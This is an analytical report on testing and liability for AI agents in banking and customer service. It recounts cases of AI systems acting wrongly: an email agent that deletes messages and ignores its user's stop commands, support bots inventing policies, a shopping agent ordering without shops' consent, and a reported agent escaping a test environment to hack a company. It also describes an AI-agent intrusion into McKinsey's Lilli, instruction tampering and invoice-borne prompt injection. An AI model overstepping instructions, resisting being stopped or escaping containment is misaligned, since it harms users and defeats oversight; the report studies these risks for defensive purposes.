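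### Deloitte's false references

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000 (CFO Dive), to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The published report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

Deloitte had permission to use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte told Australia's finance department that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department said Deloitte had apologised to it for the errors without saying that AI had caused them, and had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about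 its use of AI.

Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value, after the employment department demanded it back. Deloitte also corrected the references and the summary of the court case, but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

The department had bought an "independent assurance review", so Deloitte was using AI in its own work while selling assurance on someone else's automated system. Its checks missed the false references, which a university researcher noticed and reported to journalists. Deloitte then reviewed the report under the direction of its own chief risk officer and called this review independent. A bank would class such a review as part of its second line of defence, which is internal.

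### The flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey's employees use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's research and analyse documents. In February 2026, the security company CodeWall used its own AI agent to try to break into Lilli, without giving the agent a login. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's main database, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts in the database.

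McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* sets out both accounts without endorsing either.

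The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. CodeWall's totals, including the 46.5 million messages, describe what its agent could reach, not what it read, and the company says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws. CodeWall sells this kind of test and gains from a dramatic account, while McKinsey has clients to reassure. Neither has published enough evidence for an outsider to determine how much CodeWall saw.

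The weakness was in the software around the model. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parts of the platform did not require a login, so nobody had to manipulate the model into breaking its rules. D'Angelo's company also sells AI security tools, but the description matches CodeWall's own account.

The database also held the instructions that control how Lilli answers. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them, for example to make Lilli give consultants subtly wrong advice. On a refund agent, the same flaw would let an attacker delete a £50 limit that existed only in the instructions. Earlier test results would no longer apply, because customers would be using a different version from the one that passed. A firm can detect such a change by having separate software regularly compare the instructions in use with the approved copy.

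Looking up every reference would have caught the errors in Deloitte's answers, and a security test would have caught McKinsey's access vulnerability, but neither check would have caught both problems. No agent took a wrong action for a customer in either case, so the two incidents provide little evidence about how well consultancies test the actions of agents they build.

### What suppliers disclose

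Many deployers buy their agents, so they depend partly on what the supplier tells them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 widely used agents, including 13 products for automating work in businesses. It records 45 facts about each agent, such as its tools, approval settings and safety tests. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries.

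The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is mainly a customer-service product. Developers reported capability test scores for nine of the 30, so suppliers publish evidence that an agent can do the work more often than evidence that it does so safely.

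Suppliers of the business products disclosed the least. Information was missing for 66% of the safety entries that applied to these products, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The suppliers mostly treated safety as data security and compliance, and often left it to the buyer to restrict what the agent does. Four of the 30 agents, three of them business products, had no documented way to stop them.

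A supplier with a missing entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used public material and did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantial comments. Suppliers may also show unpublished results to business customers under confidentiality agreements. The index stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out agents built for a single field, including some specialised customer-service products. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found limited information on safety, but it used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

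Businesses configure HubSpot's Breeze agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues found that an outside company had tested the platform's security, but HubSpot had not published the method or results. By default, a person must approve the agents' actions, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can run without approval. Customers cannot inspect the model, and they may use the agents in ways HubSpot did not foresee.

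Even a supplier that discloses everything can answer only some of a deployer's questions:

| Supplier's evidence | What a deployer can learn from it | What the deployer still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report on the model | How the model responded to the developer's attacks | The same model with the deployer's instructions and tools |
| Score on a public benchmark | Whether the agent can do similar work | Its own policy, records and customers |
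| Security test of the platform | Whether outsiders could break in | Whether a logged-in customer can talk the agent into a payment |

Suppose a supplier reports that its refund agent completed 5,000 tests in a demonstration shop without a failure. A bank cannot assume the result holds for its own customers, because its refund policy and tools are different. But it can ask what failures the supplier found before the agent passed. If the agent used to issue a second refund when the confirmation of the first was lost, for example, the bank would know to test for that first.

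### How teams evaluate agents in practice

The best evidence across industries comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or on trial. About 40% of these systems mainly served external customers, and 52% served the firm's own employees.

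In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. At 99% success per step, an agent would complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time. Short runs therefore make an error less likely, but they don't limit the harm from any one step, since an agent can send money to a stranger in its first tool call.

Customer-facing systems tended to have further restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions, access only to selected documents and required approval at critical steps. These resemble the limits banks use and suggest that many firms make agents reliable by giving them less to decide.

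Practice is weaker on testing before release. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given the new version with results from users who keep the old one. The other five had built their own benchmarks. Some teams had good reasons for not having one. Collecting and labelling realistic cases took months in regulated fields, and one supplier's product varied too much between clients for a shared benchmark.

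An A/B test is a poor substitute for a set of test tasks when the agent handles money, because the firm is experimenting on its customers. Suppose the old refund agent makes a mistake in 1% of cases and the new version makes one in 2%. By the standard formula, the bank would need about 2,300 refunds in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then the new version would have made about 46 wrong refunds, and the comparison works only if somebody finds them. Test tasks could reveal the same weakness before the new version dealt with any customers.

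Human review was the most common evaluation method. Among the survey respondents who answered this question, 74% used it, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used programmed rules, and many combined methods. Human review is valuable when recognising the right answer takes expertise. But Pan and colleagues describe reviewers as checking outputs for correctness, and a reviewer who sees only the agent's reply won't notice that it issued a refund twice. Programmed rules were the least common of the three methods, but they are the cheapest way to compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

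Only 39% of teams compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same job. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, while governance was the top priority for 3%. Most respondents build agents, so governance may be someone else's job in their firms. Still, builders know the most about how an agent fails, and few of them give priority to who may approve or stop it.

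The interviews also confirm that a supplier's update can be a material change. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because a new model could break a system built around how the old one behaved.

These percentages are rough, because only 31 respondents answered the question on evaluation methods. Even with a random sample, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The sample wasn't random, since Pan and colleagues found interviewees through professional contacts and respondents through AI events and courses, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Teams that agree to discuss their methods with researchers are probably more careful than average. The data also predate the current models, and firms may have let agents run for longer since.

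### Systems withdrawn after release

Some firms discover problems only after release. Applause, which sells software testing, surveyed organisations for a 2026 report on AI quality. According to the trade publication QA Financial, more than half had released features that use AI, and a "significant share" of AI projects were later withdrawn or switched off because of cost, performance or quality.

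QA Financial doesn't give a percentage for the withdrawals or the number of organisations surveyed, and the survey covers all kinds of AI features, including ones that take no actions. The reported results therefore can't show how often firms withdraw customer-facing agents. Applause also benefits if firms worry about releasing untested AI.

A better survey would count agents separately and ask what led each firm to withdraw one. Switching off an agent because it costs more than it saves is an ordinary business decision. A firm that stops its agent after its own daily check finds two wrong refunds is doing what it should. But if customers found the errors first, the tests or the monitoring failed.

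## What has gone wrong with customers, and who bore the loss?

Customers, small shops and a trade union exposed most of the failures described below. The cases began as disputes over a fare, a software subscription, 45 jobs and some unwanted orders. Only some involved an agent taking a wrong action.

### Two wrong answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon instead.

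Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It added that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it will probably discourage most firms from making the same argument.

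Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had a similar problem in April 2025. The program was logging some users out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to the company, and "Sam", an AI support bot, replied that a subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, blamed the logouts on a change to the program's security, and said the company had refunded the user and would label AI replies to support emails.

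The bot didn't change anyone's account, but its answer probably cost Cursor more than Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline, because Cursor lost paying customers. Labelling the replies was a good idea, but customers can't tell from a label which of the bot's statements are false.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff, and said it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors.

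Even the bank's own figure only weakly supports cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is roughly a week's work for nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but the saved calls could not have justified most of them.

The voice bot may have correctly answered every call it took, but management was wrong to infer from its results how many staff the bank still needed. The bank could have tested this by introducing the bot for a random half of callers and comparing how many in each half still had to speak to a person, including those who rang back the next day. The 45 employees had to worry about losing their jobs, and customers may have waited longer, though nobody has published by how much.

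### The stolen keys of a chat agent

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, its supplier, connected it to each company's customer records with access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers, who investigated the thefts, put the number of companies at more than 700.

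The attackers had got into Salesloft's code storage and from there into Drift's systems, where they found the tokens. They then searched the copied records for passwords and other keys. Cloudflare, an internet security company, found 104 of its keys in the stolen data and replaced them all. It told customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose, even though the break-in had happened at a supplier.

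The theft did not require tricking the chat agent, so a company could have tested any number of conversations without finding this weakness. Salesloft could have found it with a security test of its own systems. Before connecting Drift, the companies that used it could have asked whether an agent that books sales meetings needs to read the text of every support case. A token limited to names and appointments would have been much less useful to a thief.

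### Two wrong actions in 2026

Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent places orders on other shops' websites for people using Amazon's app. In January 2026, CNBC reported complaints from small shops that had never agreed to sell through Amazon. They had found their products in its app and received orders from the agent, some for items that were out of stock. Amazon said shops could opt out.

An order for a sold-out item harms both the shopper, who doesn't get it, and the shop, which has to cancel and explain. Amazon could have found this error by comparing its listings with the shops' current stock. But if a shop didn't want to sell through Amazon at all, even a correct order was unwelcome, and a test that checks only whether the shopper got what she asked for would miss the problem. Amazon caused that problem by deciding to include shops unless they objected.

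In the other case, a consumer was running the agent herself. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails she could delete. She told it not to act without her approval. According to Yue, this had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarise the earlier conversation to make room, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and kept going despite the messages she sent from her phone, so she ran to the computer to stop it.

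Yue had tested the agent's actions and run the test many times, which is more than most customers would do. But the practice inbox was smaller than the real one, and the failure depended on size. A bank could make the same mistake by testing a refund agent on invented customers with ten transactions each when some real customers have thousands. Giving the agent permission to read emails but not delete them would have prevented the loss, whatever happened to the instruction.

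| Case | Where the main fault lay | What could have found it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | An answer | Comparing replies with the fare policy |
| Cursor | An answer | Asking about faults that no policy covers |
| Commonwealth Bank | A management decision | A trial with a comparison group |
| Salesloft Drift | A supplier, and broad permissions | A security test and a review of access |
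| Amazon | An action, and a management decision | Checking orders against stock and the shops' consent |
| OpenClaw | An action, and a permission | A practice inbox as large as the real one |

Action tests of the kind Sierra popularised would have helped with only the last two cases. But outsiders notice wrong answers more easily than wrong actions, so this doesn't count against such tests. Moffatt could show the tribunal a screenshot of what the chatbot wrote. A customer whose refund went to a stranger sees only that no money has arrived, and the bank may attribute this to a delay.

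### What incident counts measure

Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) reports that the annual number of AI incidents in financial services rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. This increase does not establish that banks' AI has become eight times as dangerous.

The figures come from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses software to find news reports about AI that caused harm or could have. The count therefore depends on how much firms and criminals use AI, how often something goes wrong, and how often journalists write about it:

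recorded incidents = uses × failure rate × share reported

If AI use grew fourfold and journalists became twice as likely to report a failure, the count would rise eightfold even if the failure rate stayed the same. Use and reporting probably both grew, since 2022 was the last year before ChatGPT made AI a daily news subject. Use is still growing quickly. According to Deloitte, 63% of bank employees use AI every week in 2026, up from 30% a year earlier, although the earlier figure covers financial services more broadly.

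Much of the rise does not seem specific to finance. In the monitor's other figures, financial services made up 1.8% of all recorded incidents in 2021 and 5.2% in 2025, so their share nearly tripled. If the share in 2022 was close to that of 2021, the total across all industries must also have nearly tripled to produce an eightfold rise. The share may have grown because banks are having more trouble with AI, or because criminals are using AI more against banks' customers. A fraudster who clones a voice to trick a customer into making a payment can add to the count for financial services even if the bank uses no AI.

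Deloitte's summary also exaggerates the most recent rise, claiming that the industry recorded more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The body of the report gives 247 incidents by May 2026, 20% more than in the same period of 2025. That implies about 206 by May 2025, and at that pace well over 400 for the year. The summary could be true only if incidents jumped very sharply in June 2026. A 20% rise in a year when use of AI may have doubled is, if anything, mildly reassuring. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in the more alarming figure.

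The count also leaves out many incidents. Deloitte acknowledges that some events never become public. Banks settle complaints privately, and a newspaper is unlikely to cover a £12 refund that went to the wrong person. Even a published complaint might not mention AI, because the customer may not know that an AI agent handled her request.

The bank may not know that an agent caused the error either. Deloitte surveyed 135 senior leaders at large banks, and 72% of the banks had recorded fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register. Only 44% monitored the risks of agents from development through to use. A complaints team would struggle to trace a pattern of wrong refunds to an agent that the bank has not recorded.

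An incident count is therefore a poor measure of how often agents fail, and it can't show whether testing has improved. Individual incidents are more useful because a deployer can turn each one into a test, as an airline could by asking its own chatbot Moffatt's question.

### When the agent belongs to the firm

The tribunal in the Air Canada case applied the ordinary rule that a firm must take reasonable care to ensure the information it gives customers is accurate, whether it comes from an employee, a web page or a chatbot. The firm therefore can't pass the loss to the customer by blaming the software. It may have a claim against its supplier, depending on their contract, but this doesn't affect the customer's claim.

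Wrong actions can be simpler, because the firm's records show what happened. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, treats an incorrect transfer as an error that the bank must investigate and correct. The customer generally has 60 days from the statement showing the error to report it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days in most cases if it puts the disputed money back in the meantime. If the bank's own agent takes $1,200 from an account to pay a $120 bill, the customer doesn't have to prove that the agent was badly tested.

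These rules put the loss on the party best able to test the agent, which is a good start. A bank that pays for all wrong transfers has a reason to prevent them, and it controls the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. It can also spread the cost of testing over thousands of customers.

But a wrong refusal costs the bank money only if somebody notices it. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a £12 refund to 1,000 customers, and 30 of them successfully challenge the decision, the bank pays £360 and keeps £11,640 that it should have paid out. Refunding 1,000 customers twice would cost the bank £12,000 unless it could recover the money. A bank that tested only to protect its profits would therefore focus on double refunds and make almost no effort to find wrong refusals, so someone outside its finance department needs to check the refusals.

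Responsibility also becomes less clear when a customer lets someone else use her account. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms that took effect on 24 November and make customers responsible for what that person does in their accounts, "including actions made through Wells Fargo AI-powered tools". The summary doesn't distinguish between actions the person asked for and mistakes made by the tool. Holding the customer responsible is reasonable if her son asks the bank's assistant to send $500 to a friend and it does so. It would be much less reasonable if he asked for $50 and the assistant sent $500, because the bank built the assistant.

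### When the agent belongs to the customer

In October 2026, large American banks told Axios that they were detecting customers' personal AI agents inside online accounts. Many customers had given the agent their username and password, which violated the bank's terms, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. The banks had not vetted these agents.

Within weeks, several banks changed their terms. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, describes the changes:

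| Bank | What the bank did | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Barred third parties from logging in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accepts all risks and losses | 27 October |
| Citi | Made customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it | Mid-November |
| PNC | Changed its terms on outside agents | Mid-November |
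| Wells Fargo | Treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority | 24 November |

Bank of America warned customers on 27 October not to give their login details to AI agents, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Citi's new terms do not apply to its own agents.

Wells Fargo's terms attracted the most attention because they require a customer who stops using an agent to withdraw its access in time, keep proof that she did so, and show it to the bank on request. She is liable for what the agent does until she tells the bank. Wells Fargo says it has no duty to check an agent's authority and doesn't review the transactions agents make. It also reserves the right to block particular agents.

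Much of this is an old rule applied to software. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), the version in force from May, already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". But for people, the bank also let customers limit access. A customer could give her accountant a separate username and password to view balances but not move money. Wells Fargo could offer the same for agents. A read-only login would let an agent compare savings rates without being able to empty the account, and the bank could end that access itself, which would avoid most disputes about proof.

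### What Regulation E says about access a customer has granted

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, bars banks from using their terms to waive the rights it gives consumers. According to Colliander, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge in their terms that those terms apply only as far as the law allows. Who pays for an outside agent's mistake therefore depends partly on how courts read Regulation E.

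Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals her bank card and she reports it within two business days of discovering the loss, she generally loses no more than $50. If she waits longer, she may lose up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

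A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person her card or login details, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised, even if the person took more than she allowed. For example, someone who lends her card to a friend to withdraw $40 has no claim under this rule if he withdraws $400. The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

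Banks argue that an AI agent is like the friend to whom a customer has given access. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents retail banks, says only that the limits on a consumer's losses "may not apply when agents are involved", although its members would benefit if the limits did not apply. Colliander notes that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer has given access. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect litigation.

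The dispute starts with the regulation's definition of a "person", which covers people and organisations but not software. A bank can argue that the person is the company operating the agent, or that the agent is a tool and the customer therefore made the transfer herself. She bears the loss under either argument. The second is the more natural reading for a program like OpenClaw, which runs on the customer's own computer with no company operating it.

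The answer may well differ with what went wrong. Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay a $120 electricity bill.

If the agent misreads the bill and pays $1,200, the banks have the stronger case, because she gave the agent access and it exceeded its authority, much like the situation with the friend and the card. She may get the money back from the electricity company, but probably not from the bank.

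If thieves break into the agent supplier's computers, steal her password and log in themselves, her case is much better. She never gave them access, and under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the customer's login details from her by fraud or robbery. Here the thieves took the details from the supplier, which should, if anything, help her. Under the commentary, a consumer's carelessness, such as writing her PIN on the card, also doesn't increase her liability. Citi's term on hacked tools therefore looks the most open to challenge.

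In a prompt injection attack, a thief could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent send him money, using access the customer granted. A court would have to decide whether the thief or the agent made the transfer.

Wells Fargo's demand for proof also raises a question that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, put to American Banker: what happens if a customer can show that she ordered the agent to stop, but it carries on? Under Regulation E, the important step is telling the bank. Once she has done that, the agent's later transfers should count as unauthorised, even if she has lost the evidence of what she told the agent. If she told only the agent, that evidence may not help her with the bank.

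PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a payments news site's report on a banking conference, also notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Credit cards are covered by a separate federal rule, Regulation Z, which lets customers raise some complaints about the goods with the card company. If an agent buys shoes in the wrong size, the customer's ability to dispute the charge could therefore depend on which card the agent used.

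### Why banks are refusing the risk

A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do. When an agent logs in with the customer's password and asks to move $5,000, the bank sees a valid login and a valid request, but not the customer's instruction to the agent never to move more than $500. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than every click, so there may be no approval for the bank to check.

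Banks are partly responsible for this blindness. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consultancy Cognizant, says that checks made only at login are holding banks back. If a bank asked customers to confirm each new payee on their phones, it would know before sending the payment whether they wanted it. This would also stop many prompt injections, although customers who get too many of these requests will start approving them without reading them.

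Banks also have commercial reasons to block outside agents. An agent that looks for the best savings rate every night could move money out of accounts that pay almost nothing. On $10,000, the difference between 0.5% and 3.5% is $300 a year, which the bank now keeps. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are blocking outside agents while building their own. The security concern may still be valid, but banks have little reason to find a way for outside agents to work safely.

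So far the sums are probably small. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them, and considers it reasonable for banks to act now. Setting clear terms before the losses arrive is certainly better than arguing afterwards, but it is an open question whether these are the right terms.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting liability to customers who let agents into their accounts. The inquiry became public in December, weeks after the terms changed, and is not a finding that any bank broke the law. New York had signalled a similar concern in June, when Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of its financial regulator, said she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the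 use of AI grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*).

California could usefully examine what customers do after reading the terms. A clause that applies only "as far as the law allows" may be legal, but few customers know what the law allows. Someone who loses $3,000 to a thief and reads that she uses agents at her own risk may never file the claim that Regulation E entitles her to make, in which case the bank avoids the loss without having to win a legal dispute.

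### Who has a reason to test outside agents?

The new terms put the loss on the customer, the party least able to test the agent. She can't see its instructions, run it 5,000 times or find out when its supplier changes the model. Even Yue, an expert who had practised for weeks, was caught out. The terms give the customer a reason to choose a reputable agent, limit the money in the account it uses and withdraw access when something looks wrong, but none of these steps makes the agent itself more reliable.

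The agent's supplier can test it properly because it knows how the agent works, and it can repair a fault for all of its many customers at once. At the banking conference, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is the best of the proposals for an agent that misreads a bill, because the party that can prevent the error would pay for it. The idea has some popular support. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, in which 39% of respondents would hold the AI company liable, 20% would hold the customer liable, and 15% would divide the loss depending on the situation. The survey measured opinion and did not test which rule would reduce losses.

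A rule that makes suppliers pay when their software exceeds a customer's instructions would face two practical difficulties. The supplier usually holds the record of what the customer told the agent, and the rule would give it a reason to keep that record vague. The rule would therefore need to presume against a supplier that can't show what the instructions were. Some agents also have no supplier that could pay. OpenClaw is free software, and a customer who runs it with her own settings has no company to claim from. Insurance might cover some of these losses, but only if an insurer can estimate how often they occur.

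Banks can't test every outside agent, but, like Ingram Micro, they can test whether their own systems stop a faulty request, such as a first payment of $5,000 to a stranger. They can also offer read-only access and spending limits. A bank has less reason to do this work if the terms leave it with none of the loss.

If banks had to pay for everything, an agent's supplier could release a careless product knowing that someone else would cover its mistakes, and banks would probably respond by blocking all outside agents. It would be better to divide losses according to what each party controls. The supplier would pay when its agent goes beyond the customer's instructions, and the bank would pay when it lets through a payment that breaks a limit the customer set with the bank. The customer would pay for instructions she gave and later regretted. She would still have to argue about which of the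 three had happened, but in the first two cases the loss would fall on a company that could have tested for the fault.

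## What do financial supervisors and the law require?

Few binding rules require a bank to test what its AI agent does before customers use it. Supervisors mostly rely on general duties, such as managing risk and avoiding harm to customers, and on guidance that firms may depart from. The most detailed guidance on agents comes from the FSB, which published the final version on 15 October 2026.

The guidance contains twelve voluntary practices, according to DIGIT. Four cover governance across the whole firm, and eight cover how the firm manages each AI system from first assessment onwards. The FSB's charter states that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, so a bank can ignore all twelve without breaking the law, though its national supervisor might ask why. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, the law firm Skadden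 expects the practices to influence how supervisors work and advises financial firms to compare their own governance with them.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October. The draft had listed human approval of high-risk actions among several steps firms take. The final text recommends clear, risk-based triggers for approval and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reports. The FSB attributed the change partly to feedback on the draft and to the distinct risks of agents. Policymakers had also become more worried after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company.

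The FSB was right to drop the idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees". Some personnel controls suit agents, such as giving each one its own login and a named manager. But a manager who watches a new employee handle ten refunds correctly can reasonably expect the eleventh to go well, while an agent with the same record may fail on the eleventh because the customer worded the request differently.

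### What the FSB recommends

The June draft explains most of the practices in more detail than the press reports of the final version do, but the FSB revised its advice on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers before October.

The FSB draft says firms need to consider whether an agent achieved its objective and whether its actions were appropriate. This amounts to action testing, though the draft doesn't use that term. But the draft sets no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate. One bank could run 20 test conversations and another 20,000, and both could say they had followed the guidance. If neither found a failure, the first bank's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, while the second's would probably be below 0.015%.

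After release, firms should regularly assess an agent's actions and their consequences as well as its output. The reviewers should not have helped design the agent. They need a record of the tools and data it used, its reasoning at each decision and the final result. The reasoning is the least reliable part of that record. An annex to the draft warns that the steps a language model describes may differ from those it followed. A reviewer investigating a wrong refund should therefore trust the log of tool calls over the agent's explanation.

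A bank that buys its agent should secure rights to information, access and audit in the contract. A small bank may struggle to get these from a large model developer, so the draft suggests pooled audits, in which several firms share the work of examining one supplier. If a supplier still discloses too little, the bank can run more tests itself, restrict the agent to low-risk work or have staff approve more of its actions. If none of this reduces the risk enough, the bank "may decide not to use" the product, but the draft does not forbid using it.

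The draft also encourages firms to share information about incidents and near-misses with each other. It doesn't call for them to publish this information, or to disclose their use of AI to customers in every case.

### The United States

American banks have strong guidance on checking models, but it leaves out AI agents. In 2011, federal bank regulators advised banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers, which is one reason large banks have validation teams. The regulators replaced that guidance in 2026. Supervisors still expect an independent check of a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, for example, but the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are changing quickly. Supervisors have no equivalent guidance for AI agents, including those that can move a borrower's money.

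Regulators can still act against unsafe practices of any kind, and Regulation E requires banks to correct wrong transfers. Both give banks a reason to test their agents, but neither specifies what the tests should cover.

Voluntary frameworks fill part of the gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a general framework for AI risk in 2023. It recommends that regular assessments involve outside assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The Treasury has since released a version for financial firms. NIST's work on agents is newer, and the FSB draft cites it as an example of best practice still under development.

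Banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of a computer incident that seriously disrupts their services. The bank would have to report it if the refund agent crashed the payment system for a day, but the rule probably wouldn't apply if the agent paid 300 wrong refunds a month while every system kept running.

States add their own rules. New York requires the financial firms it supervises to have a qualified person try to break into their systems every year, and to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The break-in test could find a flaw like the one in McKinsey's Lilli, but it could not detect that a refund agent regularly pays the wrong customer.

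### The United Kingdom

The FCA relies on its existing rules for AI agents. On 24 November 2026 it published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a bank and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if a supplier built it. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and how they would control those risks in real time and under stress.

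The most important existing rule is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. It also requires them to test communications where appropriate and to monitor the outcomes customers receive. The testing requirement therefore applies more clearly to what the agent writes than to what it does. But to monitor outcomes properly, a bank would have to look for customers whom the agent wrongly refused a refund, and its profit motive alone gives it little reason to do so.

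The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, expects banks to have their models independently validated. Its policy applies only to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which excludes many smaller banks. The policy defines "model" broadly enough to include AI, but it predates customer-facing agents and doesn't explain how to validate them.

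The FCA also runs a live testing scheme, part of its AI Lab, in which selected firms try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The scheme addresses a weakness of laboratory tests, because real customers behave in ways that simulated ones don't. But it is voluntary, the firms that apply are probably more careful than average, and taking part does not mean the FCA has approved the system.

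British firms must promptly tell the FCA about problems that could seriously harm customers. The rule is broad enough to cover an agent that empties someone's account. But the firm has to judge what counts as serious, so two banks with the same number of wrong refunds could reasonably differ on whether to report them.

The FCA's expectations also cover customers' own agents. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities that would create for the firm. These are the right questions, but the FCA leaves firms to answer them. The American banks that changed their terms in October and November had made customers liable for such payments.

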